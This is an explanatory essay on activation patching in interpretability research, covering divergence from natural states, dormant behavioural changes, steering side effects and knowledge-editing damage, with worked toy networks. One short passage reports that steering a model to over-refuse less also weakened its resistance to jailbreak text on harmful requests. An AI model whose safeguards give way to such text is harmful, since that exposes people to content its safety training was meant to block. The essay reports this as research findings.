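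Most pairs of states do not produce a divergence in this example. A short integration shows that about 9.5% of patches land outside the disc if the states fill it evenly and the experimenter pairs them at random. When Grant and colleagues call divergence guaranteed, they mean that an experimenter who patches enough pairs will eventually produce it.

They extend the result to other shapes, with axis-aligned boxes as the exception. To see why boxes escape, consider what a shape needs in order to contain every patched state. Whenever (s₁, s₂) and (b₁, b₂) are natural, (s₁, b₂) must be natural too, so every first coordinate that occurs at all must occur with every second coordinate that occurs. A connected region with this property is a rectangle whose sides are parallel to the patched axes, or a box in higher dimensions. (A set with gaps can also have the property, as the four corners of such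 a rectangle do.)

If a network's natural states fill a square, patching one coordinate from one state into another is certain to give a state inside the square only if its sides line up with the patched axes. For example, in a square with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the square. The rotation that DAS learns therefore affects how far its patched states diverge from natural ones, but its training loss does not favour rotations that keep them in range.

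If the natural states fill a box, patched states stay within the natural range, but patching can still change how often each state occurs. If the two coordinates are usually both high or both low, patching random pairs will produce many states with one high and one low value, which the network rarely produces. Patching preserves the distribution of states only if the coordinates it separates are independent.

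Patching the whole state keeps the patched location within the network's natural range, but the inserted state may still be inconsistent with the rest of the base run, as in the name circuit.

### Divergence in language models

Some experiments move states a long way on purpose. Grant and colleagues cite work that multiplies the values of features by up to 15. To find out whether more ordinary interventions diverge as well, they compared natural and intervened states in the residual stream for three methods:

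| Method | Model | Layer | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Every layer | 100 contexts, 4 token positions each |
| Sparse autoencoder reconstruction | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Layer 25 | 2,000 states |
| Boundless DAS | Alpaca | The layer used in *Interpretability at Scale* | 1,000 states |

The mean-difference experiment repeats work by Feng and Steinhardt on how language models track which attribute belongs to which entity. The patch should make the model treat two entities as if they had swapped places, so the patched states are compared with natural states from prompts in which the entities are actually swapped.

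A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes a state as a combination of a few features from a large set, then rebuilds the state from that description. Researchers use it to edit single features, but in this experiment the rebuilt state replaces the original without any edits, so any divergence comes from reconstruction errors.

The main measure is the earth mover's distance (EMD), which is the smallest average distance that the points of one sample have to travel to turn it into the other:

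EMD(H, Ĥ) = min Σ γᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − ĥⱼ‖,

where γᵢⱼ is the share of the sample that travels from natural state hᵢ to intervened state ĥⱼ, and the minimum is over all ways of matching the two samples. For instance, if the natural states are 0 and 2 and the intervened states are 1 and 5, the cheapest matching moves 0 to 1 and 2 to 5, an average distance of 2. Grant and colleagues approximate this minimum with a faster algorithm, because an exact solution is expensive for large samples.

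Two samples of natural states also have a positive EMD, especially when there are only one or two thousand points in a space with thousands of dimensions. They therefore measure the distance between two natural samples, H and H′, as a baseline and define

divergence = EMD(H, Ĥ) − EMD(H, H′).

The distance exceeded the baseline for all three methods. Other measures also separated the intervened states from the natural ones, including the distance from each state to its nearest natural neighbour and the distance to a flat surface fitted through several neighbours.

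Grant and colleagues also plot the states in two dimensions. For mean-difference patching, they plotted layer 10 because it had the lowest EMD of any layer, so by that measure the plot shows the least divergent case. They add that a layer's EMD did not always match how divergent its states looked.

This is good evidence that divergence is common, although it comes from only three set-ups in two models. It does not show that the divergence affected any conclusion, and Grant and colleagues say that the three methods and their published claims may still be sound. EMD treats all directions alike, so a shift that has no effect on the next layer counts as much as one that changes the answer. It is also an average, so a few patches could fall far enough outside the natural range to activate a hidden pathway while barely raising the EMD.

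### When divergence is harmless

Grant and colleagues extend the idea of a null space from a matrix to any function ψ, which in practice usually stands for everything the network computes from the patched layer onwards. For a set of states X, the behavioural null space is

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}.

The null space of ψ over X contains every change v that can be added to any state in X without changing ψ's output. If ψ is a single matrix, this is the ordinary null space.

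A nonlinear function's behavioural null space can be quite different from a linear function's. Grant and colleagues describe subspaces that affect later layers only through the signs of their values. Suppose a network stores "true" as a number between 1 and 2 and "false" as a number between −2 and −1, and later layers respond only to the sign. Adding 4 to a "true" state gives a value between 5 and 6, which the network never produces, but this divergence is harmless because the output stays the same.

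However, adding 4 to a "false" state turns it positive and changes the output. The same change is therefore in the behavioural null space if X contains only "true" states, but not if X also contains "false" ones. The size of a change also matters, since subtracting 0.5 from a "true" state never changes the sign but subtracting 1.5 sometimes does. In the null space of a matrix, by contrast, any multiple of a harmless change is also harmless.

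Adding states to X can remove changes from the behavioural null space but cannot add any. A patch that seems harmless on the tested inputs may therefore affect others, which is how dormant behavioural changes arise.

Similarly, a patched state at a distance of √2·r lies outside the disc of natural states. But if the network processes it just as it processes states inside the disc, this does not affect a claim about which class the network assigns.

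### Why harm depends on the claim

Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on what the experimenter claims. In slides for their talk, Grant and colleagues use a matrix W with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2) and the vector v = (1, 1), for which Wv = 0. For a state such as h = (3, 1), this gives

Wh = (3 − 1, 6 − 2) = (2, 4),

W(h + v) = (4 − 2, 8 − 4) = (2, 4).

Adding v leaves the output unchanged, so it cannot affect a claim about what the matrix computes as a whole. But it changes all four products inside the calculation, so an experimenter who used the patched state to measure how much each hidden unit contributes would get the wrong numbers.

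The same applies to longer stretches of a network. A change that does not affect the final answer may still alter what happens in a layer along the way. Although this does not undermine a claim about the answer, it could undermine a claim about that layer.

Grant and colleagues also distinguish between claiming to have found "a" pathway that does something and claiming to have found "the" pathway that does it. In GPT-2 small, patching the learned direction in the layer 8 MLP supports only the first claim, because the position signal normally bypasses that layer.

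They call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or causes a dormant behavioural change. They consider any divergence outside the null space potentially pernicious, and admit that they have no reliable method for telling which ones are. They therefore propose a training loss meant to reduce all divergence along the directions that affect the answer.

An example in their appendix shows that the units involved need not be inactive. A network decides by the sign of

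y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and on every natural input h₁ = h₂, so the first two terms cancel and the decision depends on h₃ and h₄ alone. The base state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and the source state (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Patching only the second unit produces (1, 3, 1, 1), for which

y = 1 − 3 + ½ + ½ = −1.

This is exactly the source output, even though h₃ and h₄ still have their base values.

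Both h₁ and h₂ vary between inputs. Their difference is always zero, but a nonzero difference would change the output, so it is a dormant direction. Their sum varies without affecting the output, so it is a disconnected direction. The second unit is an equal mixture of these two directions, so this is another instance of the mechanism that Makelov and colleagues described. The example also fits the alternative interpretation of the layer 8 MLP, in which two position signals cancel in ordinary runs.

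Grant and colleagues doubt that such exact cancellation is common in practice. It would require two rows of an earlier weight matrix to be multiples of each other, unless the inputs to that matrix vary in only a few dimensions.

### A mean-difference patch that works in two ways

The main example in the paper is a small ReLU network in which a mean-difference patch activates a unit that is silent on all natural inputs. The network has four inputs and three hidden units:

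z₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5),

z₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5),

z₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The score is z₁ + z₂ + z₃. A positive score means class A, and a score of 0 means class B. Class A has two natural states, A₁ and A₂, and class B has two, B₁ and B₂.

The class averages are μ_A = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and μ_B = (0, 0, 1, 0.5). Their difference is

μ_A − μ_B = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5),

and the patch adds this vector to each class-B state.

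| State | h | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched states score above 0, so the patch has an interchange accuracy of 100%. But the two reach class A by different routes.

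The patch raises the signal into the third unit by 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 in both cases. For B₁, the signal rises from −1 to 0.5, which turns the unit on. The other two units stay at 0, so the whole score comes from a unit that is off in all four natural states. This is a wrong-mechanism success, in which a patch gives the predicted answer only because a hidden pathway is active.

For B₂, the signal into the third unit starts at −2 and rises only to −0.5, so the unit stays off. The score comes from the first unit, which outputs 0.25, as it does for the natural state A₁.

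Grant and colleagues conclude that the patch crosses the decision boundary only by activating a circuit outside the natural range. Their numbers support this for B₁ but not for B₂. The error may come from their general condition, under which a mean-difference vector activates a hidden pathway if it turns on a silent unit for at least one class-B state. The condition therefore classifies the vector, not each patch that uses it.

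The route for B₂ is native only at the level of whole units. For A₁, the first unit's weighted input of 0.75 comes entirely from h₁. For the patched B₂, the same total is

0.375 + 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.75,

and the last part comes from h₄, which is 0 in both class-A states. A claim that the first unit produces the answer would survive this, but a claim about which inputs drive the unit would not.

Disabling the third unit lowers the patched B₁'s score from 0.5 to 0 but leaves the patched B₂'s at 0.25. It does not affect the natural states, because the unit is off for all of them.

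Stronger patches mix the two routes. If the experimenter adds twice the mean difference, B₁ becomes (1, 1, 1, −1) and scores 2.5, with 2 coming from the third unit. B₂ becomes (1, 1, 1, 0) and scores 2, with 1 coming from the third unit. That unit is now active for both states, but neither classification depends on it, because the native units alone would put both states in class A. A patch can therefore activate a hidden pathway without being a wrong-mechanism success.

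### Projecting onto the convex hull

Grant and colleagues propose a check for this kind of effect, which is to move the patched state to the nearest point in the convex hull of the target class and see whether the answer still changes. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the natural states in the class. In this network, the hull of class A is the line segment between A₁ and A₂, whose points have the form

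(1 − t, t, 1, 0), with t between 0 and 1.

Both patched states have 0.5 as their first two coordinates, so the nearest point to each on the segment is the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). At the midpoint, the third unit is off and the network no longer chooses class A. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the original effect came from activity outside the natural range.

But the midpoint is the mean of class A, and the network does not assign that mean to class A either:

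z₁ = ReLU(0.375 + 0.125 − 0.5) = 0,

z₂ = ReLU(0.5 − 0.5) = 0,

z₃ = ReLU(0.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.

The score is 0, so the projection also removes the effect for B₂, although B₂ never used the third unit. Any patched state that projects to the midpoint would fail this check, whatever route its effect took.

This happens because A₁ and A₂ reach class A through different units. Moving from A₁ towards A₂ weakens A₁'s unit before A₂'s unit has turned on, and at the midpoint both are exactly at their thresholds. The problem doesn't depend on this exact tie, which comes from the numbers in the example. If both thresholds are 0.6 instead of 0.5, the patched B₁ still works only through the third unit and the patched B₂ only through the first, but every point on the segment with t between 0.3 and 0.6 now scores 0.

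Mean-difference patching is especially likely to produce states outside the network's natural range, because it moves the average of class B exactly onto the average of class A. If a class contains several distinct groups of states, its average may lie in a region between them that the network processes differently.

The projection does have a useful property. Suppose that a ReLU unit in the next layer, with weights u and bias b, is off for every natural state hᵢ of the class, so that u·hᵢ + b ≤ 0. For any weighted average with weights αᵢ that are at least 0 and sum to 1,

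u·(Σ αᵢhᵢ) + b = Σ αᵢ(u·hᵢ + b) ≤ 0.

The unit is therefore off everywhere in the hull, so a patched state projected onto the hull cannot activate any next-layer unit that is off on the whole class.

The guarantee stops at the next layer. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(0.1 − z₁ − z₂) in the original example. It is off for A₁ and A₂, where the signal is −0.15 and −0.4, but at the midpoint the signal is 0.1 and the unit turns on. The projection has then activated a unit that is silent on every natural class-A state, which is one of the things it should prevent. (This particular unit is also active on class B.)

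The check is more informative when a patch still changes the answer after projection. The patch then does not need any next-layer unit that is silent on the target class, which is evidence against a hidden pathway there. If the effect disappears, the projection may have turned off a hidden pathway, or it may have moved the state to a point where the native pathway fails too. Scoring weighted averages of unpatched, natural class-A states would reveal the second possibility. In this network, that control fails at the point where the projection puts the patched state.

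The paper's other recommendation works better here. Grant and colleagues advise experimenters to report any units that a patch activates but natural inputs do not. Such a report would list the third unit for B₁ and no units for B₂, and disabling the third unit would then show whether the answer depends on it. Making this report is harder in models such as GPT-2, because GELU rarely outputs exactly zero, so the experimenter has to choose a cutoff for counting a unit as active.

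## Behavioural changes that the patched output does not show

A patch can give the predicted answer in every test and still change how the network behaves in contexts that were not tested. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. It differs from a wrong-mechanism success, in which the patch produces the tested answer by a route the network does not use, but in their example one patch causes both.

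### What counts as dormant

Let ψ be the computation from the patched layer onwards. The behavioural null space contains the changes that leave the output of ψ the same for every state in a set X. The output can also depend on the context, meaning anything else that reaches the later layers, such as the rest of the prompt. We write N(ψ, X, C) for the set of changes that leave the output the same for every state in X and every context in a set C.

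If the experimenter tests only some of the contexts, C₁, the dormant behavioural changes are

V = N(ψ, X, C₁) \ N(ψ, X, C).

These are the changes that have no effect in any tested context but do have one somewhere in the full set.

V depends on what ψ returns. A change that never alters the predicted class may still alter the scores behind it, so it can be null when ψ returns the class but not when ψ returns the scores. The definition also includes effects that the experimenter would want. For example, a patch that makes a model treat the Colosseum as the Eiffel Tower should also change its answer to "Which country is it in?" An experimenter therefore needs to predict what the patch should do in other contexts before calling a change there a fault.

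### An example with a context input

Grant and colleagues extend their small ReLU network, in which a mean-difference patch moves state B₁ into class A by turning on a third hidden unit that is off for every natural state. The extended network has a third class, C, and a context input, v₄. It chooses the class with the highest score, and the earlier letter wins a tie:

y_A = z₁ + z₂ + 0.5z₃,

y_B = 0.25,

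y_C = z₃ + v₄ − 1.

For the patched B₁, the hidden units are (0, 0, 0.5), so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores v₄ − 0.5. The network outputs A for v₄ up to 0.75 and C above that. In the natural state A₁, the hidden units are (0.25, 0, 0). A and B score the same as in the patched state, but C scores only v₄ − 1.

Grant and colleagues say only that natural states do not give C below v₄ = 1. By calculation, the threshold for giving C is 1.25 for A₁, B₁ and B₂, and 1.5 for A₂. The patched B₁ therefore gives C between 0.75 and 1.25, where no natural state does. The table lists the scores for A, B and C in that order, followed by the network's choice.

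| State | v₄ = 0.5 | v₄ = 1.0 | v₄ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.25, 0.25, −0.5: A | 0.25, 0.25, 0: A | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5: C |
| A₂ | 0.5, 0.25, −0.5: A | 0.5, 0.25, 0: A | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5: A |
| B₁ and B₂ | 0, 0.25, −0.5: B | 0, 0.25, 0: B | 0, 0.25, 0.5: C |
| B₁ patched | 0.25, 0.25, 0: A | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5: C | 0.25, 0.25, 1: C |
| B₂ patched | 0.25, 0.25, −0.5: A | 0.25, 0.25, 0: A | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5: C |

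The patch appears to succeed when tested at v₄ = 0.5. At v₄ = 1.5, the patched B₁ gives C, but so does A₁, the state it should resemble. Of these three contexts, only v₄ = 1.0 reveals the problem. Testing B₂ would not reveal it in any context, because the patch gives B₂ exactly the same hidden unit values as A₁.

The difference between the patched B₁ and A₁, which is (−0.25, 0, 0.5) in the hidden units, fits the definition of V. Adding it to A₁ leaves the predicted class unchanged up to v₄ = 0.75 and changes it just above that. Strictly, the patch itself is not in V, because it has an effect at v₄ = 0.5, where it changes B to A as intended.

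The third unit causes both the success and the dormant change. It adds 0.25 to A's score, which is enough to win the tie, and 0.5 to C's score, which makes the switch to C happen earlier. Disabling it would remove the early switch, but B₁ would also go back to class B.

### Where a change can hide

The difference in score between A and B is 0 for the patched B₁ and for A₁, whatever the value of v₄. An experimenter who recorded only this difference would miss the change, however many contexts they tested. They would detect it by recording C's score in a single context, because the patch raises that score by 0.5 in every context.

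Real networks can hide a change more thoroughly. Suppose C's score were ReLU(z₃ + v₄ − 1). At v₄ = 0.25 it would be 0 for both A₁ and the patched B₁, and all three scores would agree. The patch would be visible only in the hidden layer, where the third unit is still active.

A patch can cause changes that go unnoticed because they appear on other prompts, in the logits of other output tokens, or in an intermediate layer. Other tokens are the easiest to check because a language model already computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, but a logit difference between two names measures only those two. In longer answers, the patch may also change the tone or length of the text while the tested fact stays correct.

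*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) adds a perturbation to a language model's activations and tests whether the model can identify where it is. The attention heads locate it with 100% accuracy at layer 3 and with 37% accuracy on average at layers 20 to 31, which is still above chance. But a perturbation added at layer 20 does not affect the model's answer, apparently because too few layers remain to turn the signal into a prediction. The answer alone would therefore suggest that the perturbation had no effect.

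*Latent Introspection* (2026) looks for such traces with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after an intermediate layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. The experimenters inject one of nine concepts and ask the model which one it is. At each layer, they measure how much information the scores carry about the injected concept, which is at most log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits.

Behavioural changes are hardest to find on other prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, so Grant and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every context.

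### Steering that fails only with a distracting passage

The clearest measurements in language models come from steering. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to rely more on a passage supplied with a question. In one example, the steered model should answer "Duke" because the passage states that Duke won the 1994 college basketball championship, although Arkansas actually won.

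They compared five ways of finding the steering direction, including DiffMean, which adds a multiple of the difference between two class averages, as mean-difference patching does. The training examples also included questions without a passage, paired with the model's original answers, to preserve its ability to answer from memory.

Goyal and Daumé then tested that ability in two ways. They asked questions with no passage at all, and they asked questions with a distractor, a passage on a related topic that does not answer the question, such as one about Kentucky winning in 1996. In both cases the right answer is the original one. These are the shares of right answers before and after steering with DiffMean:

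| Model | Contradicting passage | No passage | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 → 0.52 | 0.49 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.55 → 0.80 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.25 → 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.32 → 0.27 | 0.22 → 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.01 |

Steering met its target in every model and hardly affected questions without a passage, but it reduced accuracy with a distractor. The other four methods gave the same pattern, and accuracy with a distractor fell by 10 to 25 percentage points in all 20 combinations of model and method. General knowledge and arithmetic scores mostly held up, although one method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a general-knowledge test by 27 points.

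This is a dormant behavioural change in the practical sense, since the usual checks pass and a different kind of prompt reveals the damage. It does not show a hidden pathway, because the native pathway could produce the same results if steering makes the model rely more on whatever text comes before the question. The model would then do better with a contradicting passage, about as well with no passage, and worse with an irrelevant one.

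Goyal and Daumé found a similar pattern when they steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. Steering Llama-3.1-8B with DiffMean raised its compliance with these requests from 84% to 92% and lowered its safety score on plainly harmful requests only from 0.97 to 0.93. When they put jailbreak text, meant to get around a model's safeguards, before the harmful requests, steering lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.27.

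Here they offer an explanation based on a plot of the two main directions of variation in the models' activations, where harmful requests with jailbreak text lie close to harmless ones. Steering that makes a model more willing to answer harmless requests would then also affect its answers to these harmful ones. The plot is not a causal test, but the explanation again requires no pathway that is silent on ordinary inputs.

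### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Goyal and Daumé chose which related behaviours to check. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) instead measured how steering each behaviour in a fixed list of 67, from concision to detecting harmful intent, affects all the others. They used Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept only the steering directions that reliably changed their target behaviour, which left between 47 and 52 per model.

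A side effect can appear only if the prompt allows it, so Ong and colleagues used six sets of 16 prompts, covering ambiguous requests, coding, documents, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. For each prompt, they generated four answers at each of five steering strengths. Another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They measured each side effect as the slope of the behaviour's score against steering strength, averaged over prompts.

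Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects are not general damage from disturbing the model. The effects can also be asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough.

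Some evidence suggests that these side effects follow connections the models already use. Ong and colleagues predicted them from unsteered text alone, using one linear map from the steered layer to a later layer and a linear probe for each behaviour at the later layer. For the tenth of effects that the method ranked highest, it correctly predicted whether steering would strengthen or weaken the behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common direction would have been correct in 50% to 58%. If all the side effects ran through pathways that are inactive on ordinary text, a method trained on such text could hardly have predicted them.

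The predictions do not rule out other routes. Their rank correlation with the measured effects was only 0.27 to 0.39, although repeated measurements correlated with each other at 0.79 or more. Replacing the linear map with the actual activations after steering improved the predictions only slightly. Ong and colleagues attribute the errors to imperfect probes, but later layers that respond unusually to a steered state would cause the same kind of error, because the probes were trained only on ordinary states.

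### Edits that spread to other facts

Changes to a model's weights also affect facts that they do not target. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods, which are meant to remove a body of knowledge from a model. They used 352,961 multiple-choice questions that varied in how close they were in meaning to the biological topics targeted for removal. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all eight methods lowered accuracy most on questions close to those topics and less on more distant ones. The pattern was nearly identical in three other models, so Rinberg and colleagues attribute it to the methods rather than the model.

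A test set built around the target may still miss some of the damage. According to *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), edits can affect facts that seem unrelated but have similar hidden representations, and tests organised by subject often miss this. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) argues that a predefined set of facts cannot reveal unexpected damage elsewhere in the model's knowledge.

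Two tests of the same edits can give quite different results. *SUIT* (2025) reports scores after 100 single edits with AlphaEdit, a method that restricts the weight change so that it barely affects a stored sample of other facts. AlphaEdit scored 1.000 on preservation, which tests whether the model still gives other correct answers to the edited question, but 0.597 on relation specificity, which tests whether it still gives other facts about the same subject correctly. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers, scored 0.074 on preservation and 0.220 on relation specificity. These scores are for the edited models only, so they do not show how much editing reduced performance.

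*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) comes closer to identifying a mechanism. Edited models sometimes give the edited answer to a question that merely mentions the edited subject. The more an edit increases the last token's attention to the subject, the more probable this wrong answer becomes. This is a correlation, and heads that normally attend to the subject could produce it by attending too strongly.

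Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit can work by creating a new pathway, but these results do not establish that such a pathway causes the damage to other facts. To show that, an experimenter would have to find units that are inactive on ordinary prompts before the edit and show that disabling them restores the model's recall of the other facts.

### Reporting divergence and sampling contexts

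Grant and colleagues recommend that experimenters report any divergence outside the null space and test whether an intervention's effects depend on context.

The value of the first recommendation depends on which null space the experimenter uses. A change in the null space of the next weight matrix cannot affect that matrix's output on any prompt, so it is safe to leave out. But many later components read GPT-2 small's residual stream, and almost every direction in it affects at least one of them, so the report would have to include nearly all divergence there. An experimenter might shorten the report by leaving out changes in the null space of the tested contexts, meaning those that had no effect in them. This would remove every dormant change, because dormant changes by definition have no effect in the tested contexts.

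The size or direction of a divergence also does not reliably indicate harm. Liu and Chen found that distance from natural states at the patched site performed near or below chance at identifying patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Ong and colleagues found that similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and that a direction unlike the refusal direction could still affect refusal.

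Testing more contexts is more useful, and an experimenter can calculate how much a given number of tests establishes. If a patch changes the behaviour in a share p of contexts, the probability of seeing no change in n independent random contexts is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 300 contexts with no change, the experimenter can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. In the small network, if v₄ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the patched B₁ and A₁ give different answers in a quarter of contexts, so a test of ten random contexts would fail to show the difference only about 6% of the time. But if all the tested values of v₄ are below 0.75, no number of tests will reveal the difference.

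The bound therefore applies only to the kind of context the experimenter samples and the outputs the experimenter records. Goyal and Daumé could not have found the damage from distractors by asking more questions without a passage. A low rate may also offer little reassurance when someone can choose the context, as the writer of a jailbreak does.

Grant and colleagues think large enough test sets will suffice for many practical projects. This is reasonable for a claim about a defined set of prompts, such as the name task's templates. For a wider claim, it makes sense to vary the kind of prompt as well as the number and to include prompts where the model is close to changing its answer, because a small shift is easiest to see there. The experimenter can also run the source class's natural states in the same contexts. In the small network at v₄ = 1.5, that comparison shows the context would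 have produced class C without the patch.

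## Training interventions to stay close to natural states

Reporting divergence and sampling contexts can reveal a faulty patch only after the experimenter has made it. The experimenter can also constrain the search to favour patches that leave the network in a state it might have produced by itself. The loss in DAS depends only on the answer, and many directions can produce the same answer, so such a constraint can select among them.

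### The counterfactual latent loss

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) introduced a suitable training loss for a different purpose. The method compares two networks by patching information from one into the other. If one of them is a brain, researchers may have recorded its activity but be unable to intervene on it, so they cannot observe how it would behave after a patch. The loss therefore compares the patched state with recorded states that already carry the intended information. In a trial on recurrent networks that had learned to count, one network stood in for the brain, and the new loss transferred behaviour into it better than the alternatives.

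Grant and colleagues later reused the loss to reduce divergence. The experimenter works out which values the hypothesis's variables should have after the patch, collects m natural states from inputs where they have exactly those values, and averages them:

h_CL = (1/m) Σ hᵢ.

This average is the counterfactual latent vector, "latent" being another word for an internal state. The loss is

L_CL = ½‖h_p − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h_p, h_CL).

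The first term penalises the distance between the patched state and the average, and the second lowers the loss as their directions align. L_CL reaches its minimum of −½ when the two are identical. Training minimises L + εL_CL, where L is the usual DAS loss and the experimenter chooses the weight ε.

The linear network with three hidden units, h = x(1, 0, 1) and y = (0, 2, 1)·h, illustrates what the extra term can do. The base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The only natural state for an input of 5 is (5, 0, 5), so this is h_CL. All three directions in the table below give the right output, and the last column follows from the formula.

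| Direction | Patched state | Output | L_CL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 11.6 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 7.6 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | −0.5 |

The DAS loss does not distinguish between these directions, but L_CL is highest for the first direction, which works through the dormant second unit. L_CL is lowest for the direction along which the states naturally vary, even though half of that direction's squared length lies in the first unit, which has no effect on the output. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that a faithful direction normally has a component in the null space.

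Grant and colleagues added the loss to the Boundless DAS experiment on Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. Because the task uses continuous values, few natural states in the dataset had exactly the values needed, so they generated an extra token sequence for each patch to supply such a state. At small values of ε, the earth mover's distance between patched and natural states fell, while interchange accuracy held steady and may have improved. Some of the divergence in the original experiment was evidently not needed to control the answer. The result does not show whether the original patches used a hidden pathway, or whether the new ones avoid it.

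### Restricting the loss to causal directions

The full loss compares entire states, so it also penalises natural differences that have nothing to do with the hypothesis. A second version compares only the parts of the states that lie in the subspaces learned for the variables. For variable i, these parts are

A⁻¹DᵢA h_p and A⁻¹DᵢA h_CL,

where A is the learned matrix and Dᵢ selects the coordinates assigned to that variable. Here A can be any invertible matrix, not just a rotation. Grant and colleagues apply the same distance and cosine terms to each pair of parts, add up the results, and hold the h_CL part fixed when they compute gradients. They use this version on its own, without the DAS loss.

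Grant and colleagues tested the new loss on artificial states made of 18 numbers. Two of the numbers are features. The first is typically −1 or 1, the second is typically a whole number from 0 to 4, and each of the ten combinations is a class. Added noise makes the two features vary together, and the other 16 numbers are pure noise. After a small network had learned to name the class, they trained patches to transfer the second feature from the source state to the base state. Training on answers alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the two features and an interchange accuracy of 0.997. Training with the new loss gave a distance of 0.007 and an accuracy of 0.9988.

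Accuracy was near its ceiling with both training methods, so they differ mainly in divergence. Some of that difference may come from how the researchers selected the matrices. They kept the matrix with the highest interchange accuracy when training on answers, but the one with the lowest earth mover's distance when training with the new loss. This favours the new loss on earth mover's distance.

They also tested whether lower divergence helps a patch work on new classes. They put four closely spaced classes in one group and four widely spaced ones in another, trained a separate classifier and matrix on each group, and tested each matrix on the other group. Matrices trained with the new loss transferred better. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training explained 73% of the variance in transfer accuracy, and accuracy was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in earth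 mover's distance. But some runs trained on answers, some on the new loss, and some on both. These differences in training could have affected divergence and transfer separately, so the correlation does not show that higher divergence caused worse transfer.

The restricted loss also lacks some of the full loss's protection. A patch copies the source's coordinates for the patched variable, so DᵢA h_p = DᵢA h_s. For that variable, the loss compares the source state with the average and ignores the rest of the patched state. In the three-unit network, the source state and the average are both (5, 0, 5), so every direction in the table scores −0.5, including the one that uses the dormant unit. The restricted loss rewards a direction if the value along it depends only on the intended variable. That is enough to find the right feature among 16 noisy coordinates, but not to detect movement along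 a dormant direction.

### Resampling natural activations

An older safeguard is to take every inserted value from a real run. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests a hypothesis by making all the replacements that should not matter if the hypothesis is right, then checking whether the model performs as well as before.

Suppose the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first of three numbers is above 3, component B does the same for the second number, component D combines the two answers with "or", and component C plays no part. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input can replace its activation on the other. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, choosing a random permitted replacement at each step. If performance drops, the hypothesis has left out something the model uses.

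Redwood Research prefers resampling to zero or mean ablation because it considers those methods unprincipled ways to take a model off its natural distribution. Each resampled value is natural for its component, but values from different inputs may form a combination that the network never produces. To limit this, Redwood's algorithm takes all the unimportant inputs to a given component from the same random run.

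Later components can still respond in new ways when the inserted values are natural. McGrath and colleagues removed layers by replacing their outputs with real outputs from other prompts, and later layers still compensated. Resampling protects even less when the patch changes a single direction, because an ordinary subspace patch already takes its value along v from a real run. Such a patch produces the state (3, 2, 1) in the three-unit network.

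### Repairing a state after the intervention

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, leave the intervention as it is and then move the altered state back towards natural ones. They do this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, which they train on one billion residual-stream states from the middle layer of a Llama model. During training, it receives a mixture of a real state z and random noise e,

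z_t = (1 − t)z + te,

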